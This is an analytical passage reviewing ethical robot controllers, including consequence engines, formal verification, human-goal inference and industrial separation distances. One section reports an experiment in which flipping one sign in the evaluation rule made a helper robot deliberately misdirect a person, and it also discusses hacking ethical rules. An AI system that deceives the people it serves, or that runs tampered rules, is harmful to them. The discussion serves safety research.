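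In the fourth experiment, the proxy human ordered the robot to go to B and then walked towards A. The path still had the higher total, so the robot disobeyed, stopped the proxy human and then went to B. Vanderelst and Winfield also ran a version in which B was dangerous and A was safe. The proxy human was in no danger, and the robot went straight to B. Across the two versions, the robot broke the order only when it predicted harm to the proxy human.

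However, the last column of the table contains a flaw that these experiments didn't test. Suppose the robot could also block the path 0.3 m from A. The proxy human would stop at 0.8 m and score 0.996, while the robot would score only 0.62. Without an order, the total for this position is 1.62, and the robot would clearly prefer to stand further from danger. With an order, the totals for the two positions are 0.996 and 1.000, so the robot is almost indifferent. The order to go to B has nothing to do with where the robot should stand during a rescue, but it switches off self-preservation completely. Under Asimov's Third Law, the robot should have chosen the safer position, since it could do so without failing the person or the order.

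The preprint shows five trials of the first experiment and apparently five each of the second and third, but gives no number for the fourth. Five successes out of five are weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that succeeded only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five trials about once in 20 sets. The better evidence is that all four experiments used the same code. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the robots' goals, the order and which table was dangerous, and the robot's behaviour changed as the laws required.

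The formula also explains why the robot went to the slower of two proxy humans when they headed for two dangerous tables. The layer added the two proxy humans' scores together. If the robot can stop the slow one 1.3 m from its table or the fast one 0.5 m from the other, the sums are 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08 and 0.92 + 0.08 = 1.00. Stopping the slow one scores higher because the robot can stop it further from danger. The formula doesn't account for how soon the harm will happen or for the possibility of saving one and then the other. In ten more runs with both proxy humans set to the same speed, the robot went to whichever happened to be slower.

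Adding the scores could also hide one person's danger behind another's safety. If the code compared the sum, 1.08, with the threshold of 0.75, the sum would be well above it, and the robot would consider its own safety while somebody was walking into the hazard.

### Ordering harms instead of adding scores

Dennis and colleagues replaced the scores in the wheeled robot's consequence engine with an ordering. Their version still gives each outcome a number for its severity, such as 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. But it never adds a person's harm to the robot's. It removes actions in stages:

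1. Simulate every available action and list what would happen to the humans and to the robot.
2. Add up the severity of the outcomes for the humans under each action, and keep only the actions with the lowest sum.
3. Among those, keep only the actions with the lowest sum for the robot.
4. From what remains, choose the action that brings the robot closest to its goal.

In the imaginary scene with the hole, three of the four actions leave the person in the hole, so the second step removes them and the robot turns right. Under a weighted total, a very good result for the robot's own goal could outweigh harm to a person unless the programmers chose the weights carefully, as Winfield and his colleagues did for the wheeled robot. With an ordering, the priority of humans doesn't depend on the weights. The ordering would also correct the NAO's carelessness under orders, because the robot's safety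 would still decide between two places equally safe for the person.

But a strict ordering can require absurd sacrifices. Suppose one action makes the robot bump into a person, with a severity of 4 for her and, say, 0 for the robot. The only other action is harmless to her but sends the robot into the hole. The second step rules out the bump, so the robot destroys itself. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language can't express exceptions an engineer might want, such as letting a robot come too close to a person if it would otherwise be destroyed. The language also can't take account of context, so an outcome is equally bad in all circumstances.

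The rule still adds up harms to different people, because Dennis and colleagues wanted to minimise the number of people hurt. If bumping into someone has a severity of 4 and falling into the hole has a severity of 10, bumping into two people (8) is better than letting one fall, but bumping into three (12) is worse. Choosing the severities is therefore still an ethical decision.

### What a proof covers

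Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove that the engine followed its priorities. They used AJPF, a model checker that explores every possible execution of a program written in Java or in a language built on it. AJPF runs the program itself, so nobody has to build a simplified mathematical model that might not match it.

AJPF checked the engine on its own in a test environment that offered four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four together, and AJPF explored all of them.

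They proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts that every other action would do the same. They also proved that it selects an action that would put the robot in the hole only if every other action would put the human or the robot in the hole or involve the human in a collision. No number of successful trials could prove either result, because trials cover only some of the possible situations.

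Both results concern how the engine chooses given its predictions, not whether those predictions are correct. In the small grid version of the scene, the same kind of engine left one simulated person with no risk of falling into the hole and the other with a 71.875% chance. Dennis and colleagues calculated these figures with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The engine followed its priorities, but the robot's opening move to the far corner often left it unable to reach the second person.

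The proof also takes the priorities as given. Dennis and colleagues say their language assumes someone has already decided the priorities, and it cannot derive them from first principles.

Even so, a proof narrows the search for faults. If a person were harmed near a robot with a verified engine, an investigator would have good reason to check the simulation, the sensors and the list of actions first. Dennis and colleagues offered their system to other researchers as a virtual machine, and Bremner and colleagues later deposited the files for verifying their ethical layer, so others can repeat the checks.

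### The First Law in a grid of lava

*Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics* (Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, 2017) describes a computer simulation of the rescue experiment, built at the University of Bergen in Norway. A robot and a person move around a 15-by-15 grid where some squares are lava. They take turns, and the person goes first. Each can move one square up, down, left or right, so they are equally fast, whereas the NAO robot could move more than twice as fast as the proxy human.

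Any square can be dangerous, and the robot never finds out for certain where the person is going. Alvarez and colleagues contrast this with the NAO experiments. The NAO had to infer which of two tables the proxy human was heading for, so they aren't quite right to say it knew the goal from the start. But their robot has a harder task, because it has no list of goals. It judges danger from the direction the person is facing and the number of squares between her and the lava.

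The evaluation rule includes distance as well as direction because a person who moves only along rows and columns can zigzag towards the lava without facing it. In the main scenario, the robot rates her danger as low at six squares from the lava and high at four or fewer, and it steps in at low danger. In the illustrated run, the robot left its route after her fourth move, blocked her way to the lava and later went to its own goal.

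Alvarez and colleagues then reduced the lava to two squares and moved the person's goal so that her route passed close to the lava without crossing it. The robot still tried to stop her. They note that a robot that waits until people are very close to danger may act too late, while one that acts early will often interfere with people who are safe. They ran their scenarios many times with different starting positions, but they don't report how often the robot succeeded or interfered needlessly.

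The NAO's rule scores the place where a walk ends, so it can miss a hazard on the way. The grid robot reacts to where the person is now, so it can make the opposite mistake and raise an alarm about a hazard she is about to walk past. Scoring the shortest distance between the predicted path and the hazard could reduce both errors, as long as the prediction is accurate.

Neither rule penalizes interference. None of Asimov's laws forbids a robot to limit someone's freedom, and Alvarez and colleagues point out that a robot could obey them by never letting its owner leave the house. They suggest that the definition of harm would have to include loss of autonomy. But people disagree about when help becomes interference, so the law would need different settings for different users.

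The preprint's formula has the same gap. Suppose the proxy human is walking to A, which is safe, while the robot has no orders and is walking to B, which is dangerous. The layer must redirect the robot. Going to A and standing in the proxy human's way both total about 2.00, so small differences in distance decide between them. The layer could send the robot to block the proxy human even though she is in no danger, because the formula has no penalty for stopping her.

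Alvarez and colleagues also tried a smaller grid with two people. The robot goes first to anyone one square from the lava, then to anyone two squares away. If both people are in equal danger, it goes to the last person on its list. Unlike the NAO's rule, this one takes urgency into account, and the arbitrary choice in a tie should prevent the dithering that left both proxy humans unprotected in many of the 2014 runs. The robot still can't save everyone, and in one run they show, it failed to save the second person.

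It is unclear whether a robot that tries to save someone and fails has obeyed the First Law. People can change their minds after the robot has correctly predicted where they are going, so it can't guarantee success. Alvarez and colleagues argue that a probability of success may be enough for utilitarianism, which can weigh probabilities, but the First Law forbids the robot to allow a human to come to harm and makes no exception for bad luck.

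### Turning a helper into an aggressor

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) showed what happens when somebody changes the evaluation rule. Vanderelst and Winfield based their experiment on a shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. They imagined a robot assistant with X-ray vision that can see the ball and help the player choose.

Two marked places on the arena floor stood in for the cups, and a robot chose one by walking onto it. The NAO robot knew which was correct, but the proxy human didn't. The NAO robot could walk to either place, point to either place or do nothing. It used the proxy human's direction of movement to predict which place the proxy human would choose, and its simulation assumed that the proxy human would go wherever the NAO robot pointed.

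The safety score used the same formula as before, with d as the distance from the wrong place. Three versions of the program differed only in the line that calculated the total:

| Version | Total | Proxy human heads for the correct place | Proxy human heads for the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The proxy human's score | The robot does nothing | The robot points to the correct place |
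| Competitive | The robot's score | The robot takes the correct place and blocks the proxy human | The robot takes the correct place |
| Aggressive | Minus the proxy human's score | The robot points to the wrong place | The robot does nothing |

Putting a minus sign in front of the proxy human's score is enough to make the robot aggressive. Suppose the proxy human is heading for the correct place. If the robot does nothing, the proxy human will score about 1.00, which becomes −1.00. If the robot points to the wrong place, the proxy human will go there and score 0.08, which becomes −0.08. Because −0.08 is higher, the robot points to the wrong place. In the trials, the proxy human followed this advice.

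Vanderelst and Winfield ran three replications of each case, which is enough to demonstrate the effect. They admit that the effect is hardly surprising. They argue that to help someone, a robot has to predict what she will do and know what she wants and how she will respond to the robot. It needs the same knowledge to compete with her or deceive her, and only the evaluation differs. The better robots understand people's preferences and weaknesses, the more harm a corrupted robot could do. Building ethical robots therefore also makes it possible to build unethical ones.

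The experiment makes deception look easier than it would be with people, because the proxy human always believed the robot. A human player who lost money by following its advice would probably soon stop listening. But even one piece of false advice could do serious damage in an emergency, because the person might not get a second chance.

They discuss ways in which a robot's ethics could go wrong. A dishonest manufacturer could build in subtle behaviours that exploit its customers. They see no technical remedy for this, but think that fear of exposure and compliance with ethical standards would discourage it. Users or support engineers could also choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. This is a reason to hard-code the rules so that neither group can change them. Hard-coding them would sacrifice some of the adaptability that Vanderelst and Winfield listed as an advantage of the ethical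 layer.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider malicious hacking the most serious risk and imagine an attacker turning a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons. Engineers could encrypt the rules, or make each robot confirm them with a secure server. If the check failed, the robot would switch off its explicit ethics and keep operating. But Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that these measures would stop determined hackers, who might steal the keys.

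Their main remedy is therefore regulation. They argue that robots are tools and that people must always be responsible for what robots do, so governments need laws and a regulatory framework as well as secure software. When they wrote, some laws on weapons and product liability already applied to robots, but proposals for responsible robotics had not produced binding codes of conduct.

In the 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield advocated ethical robots and concluded that legislation was necessary to prevent misuse. By 2018, they seriously doubted that engineers should build ethical decision-making into robots that could endanger people in real use, even with strong governance. The experiments were the same in both versions, so the new conclusion rests on their assessment of the risks, especially hacking.

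One reply is that people can misuse most useful capabilities. A locksmith's skills would also serve a burglar, but few people conclude that there should be no locksmiths. Vanderelst and Winfield partly concede this point, saying that hackers can also attack driverless cars that have no explicit ethics. But they answer that such a car is much harder to weaponise than an ethical robot, whose behaviour depends on a few rules that an attacker can change.

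Their case for special caution depends on that difference, which they didn't test. They compared three versions of the same ethical layer but included no robot without one. A car that avoids pedestrians must already predict where they will walk, and an attacker could use those predictions whether or not the car had an ethical layer. Leaving out the layer would remove a line of code that is easy to edit, but much of the dangerous capability would remain. The argument is stronger for personal assistants. To deceive the player in the shell game, the robot had to know what she wanted and that she would trust it. A robot that only avoids collisions doesn't need to know either.

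Keeping the rule in one place also makes tampering easier to detect. If someone reversed the ordering in the engine that Dennis and colleagues verified, it would let a person fall into the hole when a safe action was available. Their first proof would fail, and the model checker would produce an example of the bad choice. A check before delivery could catch such a change by a manufacturer or engineer, if someone independent ran it. It wouldn't catch a hacker who changed the rule afterwards, so the robot would also need a secure way to confirm that it was still running the rule that had passed.

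## What the robot assumes about people and surroundings

To predict harm, a robot has to make assumptions about how people move, what is around them and what the robot itself can do. Vanderelst and Winfield list seven assumptions for the NAO robot, four about the proxy human and three about the robot. Others are implicit in the code or the arena. If an assumption is false, the robot may fail to rescue someone in danger or get in the way of someone who was safe.

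| Assumption | Who or what supplies it | Likely error if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The person** | | |
| She is going to A or B | Programmers write the list, and the controller chooses from it | Either |
| She won't change her mind | Programmers, for the length of each prediction | Either |
| She walks in a straight line | Programmers | Either |
| She keeps a steady speed | Cameras measure her speed, and programmers assume it will last | Missed rescue |
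| She stops 0.5 m from the robot | Programmers | Missed rescue |
| She wants her orders obeyed | Programmers, following Asimov | The robot takes a pointless risk |
| **The surroundings** | | |
| The robot knows which place is dangerous | Experimenters | Both at once |
| Reported positions are accurate | Overhead cameras | Either |
| Nothing else in the room matters | Nobody states it, but the arena was otherwise empty | Either |
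| **The robot** | | |
| It moves and stops as its model predicts | Programmers | Missed rescue |
| It will arrive in time | The controller, from both robots' estimated speeds | Missed rescue |

Nearly all of these assumptions held in the arena because the same researchers programmed the proxy human. Dennis and Fisher note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) that consequence engines generally depend on simplifying assumptions about how others move and where they are going. The experiments couldn't show how much those simplifications matter.

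### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose the proxy human is 1 m from A, the dangerous table, and the robot is 2.2 m from A, off to one side. At their usual speeds of 0.03 and 0.08 m/s, the proxy human would reach A in about 33 seconds and the robot in 27.5. The robot predicts that it will arrive first, so it sets off.

If the proxy human immediately speeds up to 0.05 m/s, it reaches A in 20 seconds, when the robot is still 0.6 m away, just too far to trigger the proxy human's collision detection. Measuring the new speed doesn't help, because the controller discards any place the robot can't reach first. After the next cycle, the robot has no rescue left to try and gives up. The rescue also fails if the proxy human keeps to 0.03 m/s but a worn joint slows the robot to 0.05 m/s, because the robot would still be 0.53 m from the table when the proxy human got there.

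A robot saves computing time by discarding options that it predicts will be too late, but this treats uncertain arrival times as exact. If harm is otherwise certain, the robot loses little by trying a rescue that will probably be a second too late.

A curved path causes less trouble. If the proxy human detours around a chair while the robot waits on the straight line to A, the proxy may pass 0.8 m from the robot and keep walking. But the robot replans every second, so it can usually correct the mistake if the detour begins early enough.

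If a person's goal is missing from the robot's list, the robot can stop her needlessly or fail to stop her when she is in danger. For example, when she walks to an unlisted window behind table A, her gaze is closest to A, so the robot infers that she is going to A. It would stop her if A were dangerous, even if the window were safe, and let her go if A were safe, even if the window were dangerous.

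The NAO can adapt when the proxy human changes its mind, because it infers the goal again in every cycle. If the proxy human turns from B to A when it is 0.9 m from A, the robot has 30 seconds before it arrives, enough to cover 2.4 m. A person walking at 1 m/s would reach A before the robot's next decision.

The assumption that the person will stop is probably the weakest. The NAO's simulation counts a rescue as successful once the robot is in her way, but she could walk around it. The robot's collision detection would then hold it still, because she would be within 0.5 m, and she would continue to table A. Zapata and colleagues rely on people walking around the robot, and all 11 of their participants carried on to their goal. Like a person who hadn't noticed the danger at table A, these participants had no reason to think their goal was dangerous.

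A wrong map can cause both errors in one trial. If the experimenters had entered table A as dangerous when the dangerous table was really B, the robot would have blocked the way to the safe table and left the way to the dangerous one open.

Small measurement errors could also make the robot set off to intercept someone who is standing still. If it measured positions once a second with its own sensors, an error of 1 cm would make a motionless proxy human appear to move at 0.01 m/s, twice the threshold for considering a rescue.

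If the robot's simulation leaves out a hazard in the room, the intervention itself can do harm. Suppose the floor is wet beside the spot where the robot blocks a person's way, and she slips while stepping around it. The simulation would have given this action a high score because the simulated person ended up far from table A.

### Treating people as robots

The like-me assumption replaces several assumptions about people with one. Zapata and colleagues write that their robot Shadow "reads people as robots". Its model of a person includes only actions that Shadow can perform itself.

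This assumption saves the engineers a lot of work, because they don't need recordings of how people walk, and any improvement to the robot's own route planner also improves the predictions. A robot can also use the assumption to fill in missing measurements. Zapata and colleagues cite earlier work by Kennedy and colleagues, whose robot used a like-me simulation to work out where a person was looking when its sensors weren't accurate enough.

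The robot's model of a person works best when the room limits the person's choices. If there is only one gap between a sofa and a wall, almost anyone who wants to cross will go through it. The model works worst when the choice depends on the person's body, knowledge or mood.

Children are difficult to model. A child may run, stop suddenly, climb on a chair or chase a ball, but Shadow's only action is to drive to an object, so its simulation can't include climbing. Children also see the room from lower down, while Shadow samples gaze angles from one range meant for a generic human. The NAO's stopping distance would be dangerous for a running child. A child running at 3 m/s who takes half a second to react covers 1.5 m before starting to slow down, and so will hit a robot that steps into the way 0.5 m ahead.

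People with impaired movement differ from the robot in other ways. Shadow has Mecanum wheels, which let a vehicle slide sideways. Most wheelchairs can't do that, so a wheelchair user may need much more room to turn than the simulation predicts. Someone with a walking frame may pause at every step, and a robot that expects steady movement could mistake each pause for a change of plan. The robot can learn little about which obstacles a blind person has noticed from the direction she faces, because she may have found the backpack with her cane while facing straight ahead.

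People in a hurry can be hard to predict, even though they usually have a clear goal. They accelerate, cut corners and squeeze through gaps that a cautious route planner would reject. They may also look further ahead and miss what is at their feet. A robot that assumes they share its speed and safety margins will expect them to arrive later and take a wider route than they do.

No experiment with the NAO or Shadow reports results for any of these groups. This matters most for Shadow, because Zapata and colleagues intend it for care work, where many people move slowly or unsteadily. If Shadow startles someone who is unsteady, they might fall. Zapata and colleagues suggest adjusting the robot's internal model with a measure of comfort to make its movements less startling.

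Vanderelst and Winfield defend simple models of the human, arguing that they only need to be as complex as the robot and its field of work. Their examples include a shopping assistant that predicts when to approach a customer, and RIBA, a nursing robot that uses a model of the body to estimate a patient's comfort while lifting her from bed.

These examples support having a special model for each job, but they don't support the like-me assumption. RIBA's designers modelled a patient's body, not the robot's. Even a simple robot that can only drive around a room has to predict the movements of everyone who crosses that room, including children and people on crutches. An engineer can restrict the setting, though, and a crude model may be good enough in a factory that admits only trained adults.

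### People who always take the risky path

Zapata and colleagues' assumption that people "always choose the risky path" makes the reported recall of 1.0 much easier to achieve. Shadow's simulations always include a person who doesn't see the ball, and the person in the tests never avoided it. The robot therefore only had to judge correctly whether a ball was near a straight line, which requires good perception and geometry but no prediction of what people will do.

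The assumption also makes the precision look better than it would be with real people. In 54 of the robot's 88 alarms, the person was on course to hit the ball. Suppose half of them would have noticed the ball and walked around it. The robot would still have detected every remaining danger, so recall would stay at 1.0. But only 27 of the 88 alarms would have been correct, and precision would fall from 0.61 to 0.31.

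Recall could also fall if people met hazards in ways the robot didn't simulate. Someone might step back to let another person pass and trip over the ball behind her. If the tests had included six such accidents and the robot had missed them all, recall would have been 54 out of 60, or 0.9.

Assuming that people won't notice hazards is still a sensible starting point for a safety system, since a robot that assumes they will could ignore someone who doesn't. But it also means that people who are paying attention get interventions they don't need. The trials with the real robot didn't measure this drawback, because none of the walkers was watching the floor.

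### The same path with different beliefs

If a robot correctly infers that a woman is walking to a machine with a hot surface, any of these descriptions could still be true:

| What she believes and wants | Her path | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the machine is cold | Straight to the machine | Warn her, and block her way if there is no time |
| She knows it is hot and thinks she can work beside it safely | Straight to the machine | Check that she knows, then let her pass |
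| She knows it is hot and is going to switch it off | Straight to the machine | Keep out of her way |

If the robot models only her goal, it must treat all three cases alike. A rule that always blocks her is right in the first case and needless in the second. In the third, blocking her could cause an accident because the machine stays on. A rule that never blocks her is wrong in the first case and right in the other two.

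To solve this problem, the robot needs evidence about what she knows, which more accurate tracking of her path can't provide. Such evidence includes whether she looked at the warning light, whether she was in the room when someone switched the machine on, or how she answers a question. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a robot in a smoker's home might confirm that the owner knows the dangers of smoking and, if so, not intervene after that.

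The robot may also be the one with the false belief. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes understanding false beliefs as a way to handle disagreements between a user and a robot about the state of the world. For example, the robot may have missed an engineer switching the machine off. If it treats every disagreement as the person's mistake, it will protect her from a danger that no longer exists.

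### Robots that represent false beliefs

Shadow's map of what a person can see is only a rough stand-in for her beliefs. Other systems represent beliefs separately from facts. Several of the seven architectures that Bianco and Ognibene reviewed let a robot work out what a person can see from her position. They were tested mostly on cooperative jobs, such as clearing a table together. ToMnet, a neural network by Rabinowitz and colleagues, had the clearest test of false beliefs. It predicted the behaviour of simulated agents in a version of the moved-object task, and in another where agents chose between food trucks according to their desires and beliefs. ToMnet had access to all the agents' positions and actions, access that a robot in a home would not have.

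Gray and Breazeal had a robot use beliefs to choose its own actions. According to Zapata and colleagues, the robot simulated both physical actions and mental states to change what a person believed. The experiment didn't involve protecting anyone.

*MindPower* (2025) tests whether a model can correct a person's false belief after watching a video. In one example, David leaves a mug on the table and goes out, and Mia puts it in the dishwasher. When David returns and looks around, the model should answer that he thinks the mug is still on the table and that the robot should fetch it from the dishwasher. The model sees the whole video before it answers, so it doesn't have to decide when to act.

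Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MindHelper*, turned this into a test that plays out in a simulated home. Their own system, MindClaw, records where each object is and where each person thinks it is. If someone moves an apple while David is away, MindClaw updates the apple's location but not David's belief about it. The robot doesn't interrupt David while his false belief makes no difference to what he is doing. It brings him the apple only when he looks for it and can't find it.

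MindClaw completed 14.36% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4, the best general model, completed 3.80%. MindClaw intervened at the right time in 35.71% of cases where someone needed help, although the abstract gives 36.63%. When nobody needed help, it stayed silent 99.90% of the time.

MindClaw's average of 67.81% is less impressive than it looks, because another model, OneThinker, averaged 50% without ever intervening. It scored 100% for silence and 0% for helping. For a protective robot, such an average would be badly misleading, because missing an accident is usually much worse than one unnecessary interruption.

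Without its belief table, MindClaw completed no tasks, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the table is essential. MindClaw was designed around the table, so the result shows that MindClaw needs it but doesn't prove that every helpful robot needs one.

MindHelper's simulated people also include children and wheelchair users, but the reported scores don't separate them from the others. MindClaw would need two changes before it could prevent accidents. First, its belief table records where a person thinks things are. It would also need to record beliefs about hazards, because someone who knows where the stove is may not know that it is hot. Second, MindClaw waits until a false belief interferes with a task. That is fine when the task is finding an apple, but someone who wrongly believes the floor is clear could fall before the robot acts. The robot would have to combine the belief table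 with a prediction of what the false belief will lead to.

### Weighing several goals

When a robot can't tell what a person is going to do, it can keep several possibilities open and compare its actions by expected harm. For each action, it multiplies the harm under each possible goal by that goal's probability and adds the results:

expected harm of an action = sum over goals of P(goal) × harm if the robot takes that action and the person has that goal

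The robot could get the probabilities from a rule that combines the person's gaze with prior knowledge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reaching A would cause 100 units of harm, while B is safe. Calling out prevents the harm 80% of the time, but the annoyance counts as 0.1 units of harm if she was going to B. Blocking her way prevents it 95% of the time, but counts as 1 unit of harm if she was going to B.

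| Robot's action | Expected harm if A has a probability of 0.04 | Expected harm if A has a probability of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| Call out | 0.9 | 10.1 |
| Block her way | 1.2 | 3.0 |

For example, when A has a probability of 0.04, calling out leaves 0.04 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.8 units of harm from A and adds 0.96 × 0.1, or about 0.1, in annoyance. A robot that considered only the most likely goal would do nothing, because B is 24 times as likely as A. A robot that also weighs the harm calls out, and it switches to blocking when the probability of A rises above about 0.06. If reaching A caused only 1 unit of harm, doing nothing would be best at a probability of 0.04.

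The same calculation can include the person's beliefs. The robot could split "going to A" into "going to A unaware of the danger" and "going to A on purpose", and assign a larger penalty to blocking the person in the second case. Asking the person a question would then warn them and also help the robot tell which case applies.

The numbers are hard to choose. With the values above, the robot should call out whenever the probability of A exceeds about 1 in 800. Near a serious hazard it would call out almost constantly, and people would soon stop listening, so the assumed 80% would no longer hold. Warnings also become more annoying with repetition, so a better formula would give the tenth warning a larger penalty than the first.

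Considering several possible goals only helps if the true one is among them. In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a driving agent approaches a place where a pedestrian may be hidden from view. When the agent initially assigned zero probability to a pedestrian being there, it kept its speed and hit the pedestrian. Higher initial probabilities made it slow down earlier and more strongly. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a probability of zero stays zero whatever the agent observes. A protective robot therefore needs to assign some probability to "somewhere else" as a person's goal and to hazards that aren't on its map.

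People also change their goals, but most work on inferring intentions assumes that they don't, according to *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025). The paper's robot cooks with a partner who may switch recipes partway through. It keeps up to three sets of the partner's past actions that might belong to the current recipe, and infers a change when none of the sets fits any recipe it knows. To identify the new recipe quickly, it does the jobs that many recipes share, leaving its partner with jobs that only a few recipes need.

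In simulations with 870 pairs of recipes, Ghose and colleagues' method recovered from a switch between recipes faster than the three methods they compared it with. They tested one switch with a real robot, with one of the researchers as the human partner. The researcher started a berry smoothie, then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, and the robot inferred that the new goal was a fruit parfait.

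This method doesn't transfer easily to rescue. It needs a complete list of goals and has the partners take turns. The robot takes 2 to 5 seconds to choose an action, during which a walker could cover several metres. It also waits until the person's actions contradict every current explanation, and if she turns towards a hazard, that may happen only a step or two before she reaches it. But the idea of acting to get information is promising. A robot could move to where a person would have to walk around it to reach A but not B, then see what she does.

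### Lowering confidence in the model

A robot can also check whether its model of the person is working. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed this idea for a small drone flying around someone who is walking. The drone's model gives each possible step a probability:

P(step | goal, β) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Here Q is the negative sum of the step's length and the remaining distance to the goal, so direct steps have the highest Q. The number β sets how much probability the model gives to direct steps. Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model, though other researchers often call it the person's rationality. A person who walks an unexpected way may have a good reason that the model leaves out.

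Suppose a woman is 2 m from table A and the robot predicts that she is going there. She can take a 1 m step towards the table, to one side or away from it. The two values of β listed are the low and high settings that Fisac and colleagues used for comparison.

| Step | Total distance to A | Probability if β = 10 | Probability if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards A | 2.00 m | Nearly 1 | 0.35 |
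| To one side | 3.24 m | 0.000004 | 0.33 |
| Away from A | 4.00 m | 0.000000002 | 0.32 |

If the robot starts by treating the two values as equally likely and she steps towards A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of high confidence from 0.5 to 0.74. If she steps to one side, that probability falls almost to zero, and the robot predicts that she could go nearly anywhere. Between observations, the method also moves the probabilities slightly back towards equal, so that older observations count for less and the robot can regain confidence.

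Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation with the drone. In one set-up, the walkers had to go around a coffee spill that wasn't in the drone's model. The drone that adjusted its confidence almost always kept a safe distance, and it reached its goal sooner than drones with a fixed high or low β. In another set-up, the walkers went to two goals the drone knew about and then to one it didn't. All three drones kept similar distances from the walkers, but the adjusting drone reached its goal several seconds sooner.

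These results are useful for a robot that has to keep away from people, because it can respond safely to low confidence by leaving more room. A protective robot has no equivalent response. If it backs away because a woman has stepped sideways, it leaves the path to A open. If it blocks every place she might now go, it will usually get in her way unnecessarily. It might do better to move closer without blocking her, or to call out.

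The sideways step is also evidence about the room. The walkers in the experiment left the straight path because they saw the spill. A drone only needs to expect more unusual steps, but a protective robot should consider whether the person has noticed a hazard that the robot missed, and whether the next person will notice it too.

In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger groups. Their robot keeps a joint probability for each combination of goal and confidence, so its confidence in predicting how someone walks can differ from one goal to another. It represents possible futures as 8,192 simulated points, which a graphics processor moves in parallel. For one person, it can update its predictions about 125 times a second. The robot drove at up to 1.1 m/s among as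 many as five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 m room.

At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions for several people filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues solved this by ruling out fast movement for anyone standing still. This let the robot move, but it again relied on assuming that some movements have a probability of almost zero. A child who is standing still and suddenly runs would violate that assumption.

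They also report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real behaviour. They noticed that people often changed course in response to the robot, whereas Fisac and colleagues had assumed that people would not react to it.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) argues that people's behaviour keeps changing over repeated encounters with a robot, and that planners with a fixed model of the person perform worse as a result. Its model estimates a person's present strategy and, on a slower timescale, her beliefs about the robot. For a protective robot, the success of a rescue could depend on the second estimate. A woman may stop the first time the robot steps in front of her, but after it has blocked her several times for no reason, she may have learned to walk around it, even when the danger is real.

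## Does preventing harm require inferring goals?

Many of a protective robot's mistakes come from misjudging where a person is going, so an engineer might prefer a robot that didn't need to know. The example of the woman running to room 221 with a package suggests an argument that it does need to know. The argument has four premises:

1. A robot can prevent some harms only by starting early.
2. To predict harm early, it must know what the person is trying to do.
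3. It can infer this by observing her.
4. Acting on the inference does more good than harm.

If all four are true, a robot that protects people should infer their goals. Each is true of only some accidents.

### How early is early enough?

Suppose a robot must drive 4 m at 1 m/s to block a woman's way, and she is walking at 1.6 m/s. She covers 6.4 m in the four seconds this takes, so the robot must predict the accident while she is still at least 6.4 m from where it will stand. If the robot is already beside the hazard, it can wait until she is much closer. A robot that can shout also needs less time to act than one that, like Shadow, can only drive.

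A robot stationed at the hazard could even do without prediction and challenge everyone who came within 2 m. That would work at an open lift shaft, which hardly anyone has a reason to approach. Beside a stove, the robot would interrupt the cook all day, and knowing people's goals would mainly prevent those interruptions. But a robot can guard only one place this way and can't do much else at the same time.

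### Stopping when a person comes near

Industrial robots already protect people without inferring their goals. The main international standard for installing them is ISO 10218-2, which was revised in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 one, which listed four ways for people to work alongside robots but didn't explain how to implement them. A technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplied a detailed framework in 2016, and the new edition includes most of its requirements.

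One of the four methods is speed and separation monitoring. The robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before she can reach it. A mandatory annex covers the separation distance, which is the smallest gap the robot must keep while it is moving. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the calculation for constant speeds and steady braking:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + v_r² / (2a) + C + Z_d + Z_r

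Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot. The robot takes time T_r to react and T_s to brake, with deceleration a. C allows for an arm or other body part that gets past the sensors before they detect it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. In the worked example, the person walks at 1.6 m/s, and the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s².

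| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) | 1.12 m |
| The robot moves while reacting | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
| The robot moves while braking | 1.0² / (2 × 2.0) | 0.25 m |
| Allowance for body parts and measurement errors | Assumed | 0.33 m |
| Separation distance | | 1.90 m |

The formula has no term for the person's goal. It assumes she might walk straight at the robot, so if she walks past to fetch a coffee, the robot stops unnecessarily but she is still safe. If the room allows a gap of only 1.5 m, the engineer can solve the formula for v_r and limit the robot to about 0.72 m/s.

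Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the distance in the example. If the robot had to finish a calculation as slow as Shadow's (about three-quarters of a second) before it could brake, the distance would roughly double. Engineers who add goal inference to a robot therefore have a good reason to keep the inference out of the part that makes the robot stop.

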